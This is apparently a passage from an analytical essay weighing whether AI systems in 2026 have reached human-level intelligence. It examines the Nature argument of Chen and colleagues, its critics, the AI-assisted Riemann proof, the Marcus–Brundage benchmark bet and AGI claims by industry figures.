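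The economist Paul David showed in 1990 that American factories took about four decades to get large productivity gains from electricity. At first, many owners replaced a steam engine with one big electric motor and kept everything else the same. The gains came when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory around the flow of work, so factory output in 1900 greatly understated what electric motors could do.

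This could explain much of the gap between coding activity and software releases, because a company that reviews code at the same pace as before can't release much more of it. It doesn't explain the low scores on the Remote Labor Index, where agents only had to deliver a file. It also fits OpenAI poorly. The median researcher there used $2,400 worth of coding agents a day in October 2026, yet the agents completed fewer than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks unaided.

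Distrust can also be a reasonable response to unreliable systems, so the two explanations overlap. Comparing established companies with new ones that organise their work around the same models would help to separate them. If the new companies can safely leave far more work to agents, old habits were the main obstacle. If their agents fail on the same tasks, the obstacle is the systems themselves.

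## The arguments over calling today's systems human-level

Four academics at the University of California San Diego have made the best-known case that AI has already reached human level. Their article, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026), appeared in Nature in February, before any of the models now in the lead came out. Going by the summary that Erika Johnson wrote for the university, the argument runs roughly like this:

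1. General intelligence means performing well across many areas, such as maths, language, science, practical reasoning and creative work. It doesn't require perfection, mastery of every task, a human way of thinking or abilities beyond people's.
2. Individual people have general intelligence, although none of them is perfect or can do everything.
3. We judge other people's intelligence by what they say and do, so it's fair to judge models in the same way.
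4. Models now do what we would accept as enough evidence in a person.
5. So if individual people have general intelligence, current models have it too.

Chen and colleagues sort the evidence for the fourth premise into three tiers. The first is basic literacy and adequate conversation. The second is expert work, such as winning a gold medal in an academic olympiad, solving doctoral-level problems in several fields, and reasoning competently about creative and practical tasks. The third is revolutionary scientific breakthroughs. They claim that the models of early 2026 had reached the first two tiers.

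The first two premises rule out the common argument that a system can't be intelligent because it made a silly mistake. People misremember things and reason badly too. Even someone with a severe gap in one ability can still be intelligent. Henry Molaison, who could no longer form lasting memories after brain surgery in 1953, still scored above average on intelligence tests.

The step from the third premise to the fourth is weaker. As Agüera y Arcas and Norvig warned, a model that passes an exam may lack the related skills we can assume in a person, so evidence that is enough for a person may not be enough for a model. Chen and colleagues partly address this by requiring success in several fields. But there is much less evidence on practical reasoning than on maths, and nobody has reliable scores for social judgement.

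### World models, bodies and agency

Some critics say that language models lack a *world model*, an internal representation of how things are and how they would change. If we judge by behaviour, we can test for one by asking a model what would happen in an unfamiliar situation and checking its answer. The ARC-AGI-3 games test this fairly directly, and the best models now do well on them. The Dallas experiment, which looked inside a model, also gives some evidence of a world model. Neither result shows that a model's picture of ordinary life is as reliable as a person's.

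Chen and colleagues answer the objection that models have no bodies with the example of the physicist Stephen Hawking, who communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech. Nobody thought this made him less intelligent. The example shows that a person can keep and use intelligence with very little movement, but Hawking grew up walking, climbing and handling things before he became ill, so it doesn't show that intelligence can be acquired without a body. What models have learned without bodies is better evidence for that.

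They also deny that intelligence requires agency, the capacity to act on one's own initiative. According to Johnson, they think growing autonomy makes good design and oversight more urgent but doesn't make a system more intelligent. This seems right about intelligence in the ordinary sense, since an adviser who only answers questions can be very clever. But such a system still wouldn't meet the definition in OpenAI's charter, which requires autonomy.

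### Whether the new mathematics reaches the third tier

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is the best candidate for a third-tier result. The problem had not stayed open for lack of interest. In March, the mathematician Terence Tao said that a proof would need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas, according to Understanding AI. In October, he thought that people and AI might prove the hypothesis together by 2050, according to Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI*.

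It's harder to say whose breakthrough it was. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Zvi quotes Alpöge's letter, which explains that he had set himself and Claude to combine two quite different ideas from a simpler problem, one of which was already new. He then guided Claude to the right counterpart of that problem, "and then Claude began to leave me in awe". He says there were tens of moments like the one when Claude suggested the length of the series.

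On this account, the new connection began with Alpöge, and Claude supplied much of what made it work. Few people could have taken Alpöge's place, since he had finished top of his class at Harvard, won a national prize for young mathematicians, and wanted to solve this problem from the time he graduated. Alpöge and Claude together have a good claim to the third tier, but it is unproven that Claude belongs there on its own. Anthropic's attempt in August to have Claude resolve the hypothesis failed. A record of Alpöge and Claude's six weeks of messages would help a lot in judging Claude's own ability, as would an attempt by other mathematicians to get a comparable result from the same model.

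Some mathematicians wouldn't call the proof "revolutionary" for another reason. Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University says that mathematics is about why something is true and that this proof doesn't explain that at all, according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*. James Maynard thinks the proof could rank among the greatest results in mathematics once people understand it.

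Outside mathematics, the evidence is weaker. Inc. Russia, a business magazine, describes an 83-page paper on quantum gravity that the physicist Venkatesa Chandrasekaran wrote with GPT-6 Astra. Other physicists are still debating the paper, and no program like Lean can check whether it describes nature correctly.

The answer has limited bearing on the Nature argument, because hardly anyone makes a revolutionary discovery and a system could be human-level without making one.

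### Whether good performance is enough

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus think the fourth premise is the mistake. *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, a longer version of their reply in Nature, argues that doing well on tasks, even many tasks, isn't sufficient evidence of general intelligence.

Part of their case is that similar behaviour can come from very different processes. In 1964, psychologists reported training pigeons to distinguish photographs with people in them from photographs without. The pigeons also sorted pictures they had never seen, but this doesn't show that they could reason flexibly about anything else. A 2025 study found that people and language models often reached the same verdicts on the reliability of news sources. But when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold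 judgment, while the models stayed confident even if the prompt pointed out the uncertainty.

This is a good objection to tests that mark only the final answer, but a weaker one to judging by behaviour, because the researchers found the difference by looking at behaviour. A test that also scored confidence would have caught it. If a model's different way of working never led to different results, even in unusual cases, it would be hard to say what the model lacked.

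Quattrociocchi and colleagues also cite an estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu that AI will raise productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years, and ask how that fits with general intelligence. But this is a forecast, and even very able systems could take decades to change how firms work, as electric motors did. Low success rates on real tasks are better evidence for their side, because they don't depend on how quickly companies adapt.

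Their list of current weaknesses is partly out of date. They wrote that models struggle with long tasks, which is much less true now that Claude Fable 5.2 has worked on an operating system for eight days. They also wrote that models depend on people to set tasks, judge results and correct mistakes. This is still true of the Riemann proof and of much of the work that OpenAI's researchers give to coding agents.

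Finally, they accuse the other side of redefining AGI. They say the term originally meant flexible competence across many environments, and cite Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's 2007 definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. But Musser concludes that AI met some of the older definitions several years ago. The history is too mixed to show that either side is using the original meaning.

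### Whether a known mechanism rules intelligence out

In *AI and the human mind*, another reply in Nature, Alfredo Vannacci (2026) objects to the third premise. Chen and colleagues compare the outputs of people and models as if both were black boxes, but he thinks only the human mind is one. We don't fully know how minds produce behaviour, but we know how language models work because engineers built them to predict tokens. Vannacci says this explains their behaviour without supposing that they understand anything. To establish AGI, he would want evidence of behaviour that the known mechanism can't fully explain.

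One answer is that we know much less about models than this suggests. Leon Bergen, who co-wrote the original article, told Johnson that "we do not understand why we were successful". Engineers know the training procedure, but not most of what the trained weights do.

The more serious problem is that no computer program could ever pass Vannacci's test, because everything a program does follows from its mechanism. Vannacci accepts that AGI is possible in principle, but his condition seems to exclude it in practice. The test would also imply that nobody had ever been intelligent if neuroscientists one day explained the brain completely, and we wouldn't accept that conclusion.

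He is right that we can infer less about a model than about a person from the same exam result, which is a reason to test models more widely.

### Learning from less, and creating something new

Joscha Bach, an AI researcher at the California Institute for Machine Consciousness, thinks a truly intelligent system shouldn't need to take in the whole internet. Today's models do learn from far more language than people do. A child hears perhaps 100 million words by the age of 13, and developers train large models on thousands of times as many.

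Within a new task, though, models can learn quickly. With the Provider Adapter, GPT-6 Astra needed about half as many actions as people to complete unfamiliar ARC-AGI-3 levels. A fair objection is that the model's earlier reading made this possible, and that its weights retain nothing from the game. But Bach's standard is also higher than "human-level". He told Musser that a truly intelligent system would be more compact than we are, would have read far less, and would learn and reason much better.

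Ben Goertzel, who helped found AGI research, told Musser in September that Astra only did things he could do himself, but faster, and that it lacked a creative spark. He was describing his own use of Astra, so his remark doesn't imply that it can do everything he can. A system that could do everything an experienced AI researcher can do would be human-level by most definitions.

Sceptics had good reason to be careful about claims of AI creativity. In October 2025, an OpenAI researcher announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to several unsolved problems from the mathematician Paul Erdős's list. Marcus explains in *Erdosgate* that the model had found existing solutions on the web. The Riemann proof cannot be explained that way. Even if it recombines existing techniques, so does most mathematics by people.

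Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, set a higher bar for creativity in January 2026, when he said that a system should be able to come up with a breakthrough conjecture as well as prove one (Marcus, 2026, *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis*). By that standard, Claude hasn't matched the kind of contribution Riemann made with his 1859 conjecture, though almost no human has either.

### Marcus and Brundage's ten tasks

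Marcus's scepticism is easier to argue with because he has said in advance what would change his mind. In December 2024, he and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, agreed on ten tasks in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* Brundage bet that AI systems would be able to do at least eight of them by the end of 2027. If he loses, he gives $20,000 to a charity, and if he wins, Marcus gives $2,000. Both agreed that eight successes would be strong evidence of generality.

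The ten tasks can't be split among ten completely separate systems, but some tailoring is allowed, using around $1 million of computing and ten weeks of one person's work per task. Judges will decide what is technically feasible, so a task can count even if no company has attempted it. Marcus and Brundage say four of the tasks suit ordinary adults, two need an expert and four are at the limit of what the best people can do. The tasks seem to be listed in that order.

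| Task | Closest evidence by December 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| Follow a new film, including its twists and jokes | Unclear |
| Answer questions about a new novel, beyond the literal text | A whole novel fits in the context window, but accuracy is unclear |
| Write engaging short biographies without invented facts | False-answer rates differ widely between models |
| Learn almost any new video game within hours | Strong results on the simple games of ARC-AGI-3 |
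| Write persuasive legal briefs without invented cases | Praise from a company that uses Astra |
| Write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code for a non-expert | An operating system that boots, built for an engineer |
| Write Pulitzer-calibre books | One critical reader found no good fiction |
| Write Oscar-calibre screenplays | None |
| Make Nobel-calibre discoveries with little or no human help | The Riemann proof, with a good deal of expert help |
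| Turn written proofs into a form that software can check | Close, since Claude has written millions of lines of Lean |

The praise for Astra's legal work comes from Harvey, a legal AI company, and appeared in OpenAI's own announcement, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. Proof-checking may be the task closest to success. Marcus and Brundage narrowed it to proofs that use existing libraries, but a system still has to convert 20 papers out of 20. An unsigned online summary, *Jensen Huang Claims AGI Has Arrived Following OpenAI's Astra Release*, reports that in September Marcus credited Astra with only one or two of the ten tasks. That second-hand count predates the newer models.

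Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* objects that several of the tasks look more like superintelligence than AGI. The arithmetic supports this, since only six of the tasks are below the top level and a system needs at least two of the hardest four to reach eight. Hardly any person could do that, so failing to reach eight doesn't show that a system is below human level. The four tasks for ordinary adults test that better. A model that can't follow a film most teenagers can follow lacks an ability nearly everyone has, however good it is at number theory.

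### Whether there is one scale to be on

A third group thinks both sides are answering a bad question. In *Turing cycles*, the philosopher P. D. Magnus calls human-level intelligence "a complicated grab bag of abilities". He points out that 20th-century intelligence testing tempted people to treat intelligence as one thing, which caused a lot of confusion. He concludes that AI has human-level intelligence in one sense but not in another.

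A small invented example shows the difficulty. A person scores 60 for maths and 70 for fiction, and a model scores 100 and 40. To say which is higher overall, you have to choose a weight w for maths, which leaves 1 − w for fiction. The model comes out ahead if:

100w + 40(1 − w) > 60w + 70(1 − w)

This is true when w is above 3/7, or about 0.43. Someone who gives maths half the weight ranks the model higher, and someone who gives it a third ranks the person higher, although neither is mistaken about the model or the person.

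Krakauer found that one factor explained most of the differences between models. This finding only helps to rank models against one another on similar tests. It doesn't show how to weight abilities when comparing a model with a person whose strengths are quite different, so it doesn't answer Magnus.

Magnus's objection would not apply if a model scored higher than the person on both maths and fiction. The model would then come out ahead however the two were weighted, and "above human level" would be clear enough for those two abilities. The objection matters now because current systems' abilities are so uneven. We also use some words that cover many different things, such as "healthy", without much trouble, although a doctor treating somebody soon asks about something more specific.

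People who take this view would ask narrower questions about AI as well, such as whether a particular system can draft a particular kind of contract, how often it fails, whether anyone would notice, and how serious a mistake would be. These questions can be answered without judging the system's intelligence in general.

### What industry figures claim

| Who and when | Claim | Standard | Interest |
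| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Greg Brockman, OpenAI, September 2026 | AGI is here, perhaps with GPT-6 Astra | Not clearly stated | His company sells Astra |
| Jensen Huang, Nvidia, September 2026 | AGI has arrived | None given | His company sells the chips and has invested in OpenAI |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind, October 2026 | AGI in two to three years | The full cognitive range of the human brain | His company develops Gemini |
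| Shane Legg, Google DeepMind, November 2026 | 65% chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028 | Cognitive tasks that most people typically do | The same company |

Earlier in 2026, Brockman said he was "70 to 80% there", according to R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI*. He expected AGI to still be uneven but able to do almost any intellectual task people do on a computer. In September he said AGI might turn out to have been created "about this time", perhaps with Astra. OpenAI didn't formally claim this in its launch materials, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*.

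Huang has said at least twice that AGI has been achieved. In March his standard was an AI agent that creates a briefly popular app worth a billion dollars, and he put the chance of 100,000 such agents building a company like Nvidia at zero. In September he gave no standard. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) reports that Nvidia invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February, and that Huang's post also promoted the 400,000 Nvidia chips coming online next. Marcus called the post an attempt at "a takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat".

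The Next Web reports that Brockman's standard was systems generally smarter than humans. The AGI Society, which runs a research conference on the subject, found that neither he nor Huang had specified a definition, test or threshold, and that no generally accepted test for AGI exists. Researchers have proposed many, from Turing's conversation game to making coffee in a strange kitchen, and nobody has tried Astra on all of them. The society also warned against crediting Astra with other systems' work. OpenAI's proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, another famous question in mathematics, came from a more capable internal model, and Astra only helped to check it.

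Hassabis shortened his AGI forecast twice in 2026. In January he said that today's systems were "nowhere near" AGI and that it was five to ten years away. In May he said about 2030, and in October two to three years, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026). His January standard was demanding and included new theories of physics, new kinds of art and the physical skill of top athletes. Hunt (2026), in *Demis Hassabis cuts AGI timeline to two to three years*, gives the October standard only as the full cognitive range of the human brain, so it's unclear whether Hassabis still includes physical skill. He has said that some of his urgent language is meant to make governments and the public take AI more seriously.

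Legg's forecast is easier to check. In December 2025 he gave minimal AGI a 50% chance by 2028, with full AGI three to six years after it. Under the test he proposes, described in The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*, a system must pass a broad set of typical human tasks, and then teams of people with full access to it must search for months without finding a weak point. In September he still put the chance at 50% and said it was premature to claim that AGI had arrived, according to CNA's *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, FT reports*.

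In November he raised his probability of minimal AGI by 2028 from 50% to 65%, a modest change that Inc. Russia links to that month's scientific results. The odds went from 1 to 1 to about 1.9 to 1, so he treated the new evidence as roughly twice as likely if minimal AGI is coming by then as if it isn't. That caution makes sense because minimal AGI depends on things most people can do, which don't include proving the Riemann hypothesis.

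All four men work for companies that gain when investors and customers expect a lot from AI, though this doesn't make them wrong. Hassabis and Legg also have a reason to deny that OpenAI reached human-level AI first, because they work for a rival. Marcus has publicly doubted language models for years, so he has a reputation to protect. A stated standard is more useful than a guess about motives, because other people can test a system against it.

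### Which disagreements are about facts

The philosopher David Chalmers suggests testing whether a dispute is only about words by banning the disputed word and seeing what the two sides still disagree about. Banning "AGI" leaves little disagreement between what Huang said in March and what Hassabis said in January. Both could accept that an agent might build a briefly popular app and that no AI system had produced a theory like Einstein's.

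| Question | Kind of disagreement | What would help to settle it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Can models cope with new problems outside games with fixed rules? | Fact | Tests in changing situations, with people doing the same tasks |
| How much of the Riemann proof was Claude's? | Fact | The record of its work with Alpöge |
| Can a model follow a new film as well as most adults? | Fact | A blind comparison on unreleased films |
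| Will minimal AGI arrive by 2028? | Fact, once someone fixes the list of tasks | Legg's test |
| Does learning from far more text than a person disqualify a model? | Definition | A choice between judging ability and judging how a system acquired it |
| Must AGI have physical skill or goals of its own? | Definition | A decision about what the label is for |
| Does a known mechanism rule out intelligence? | Definition | An argument about the concept, since no test result would decide it |

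Reliability involves both fact and choice. Researchers can measure how often a model invents a legal case, but people have to choose how often it may do so and still count as human-level. A judge would probably choose a lower rate than a student who wants a summary of the case.
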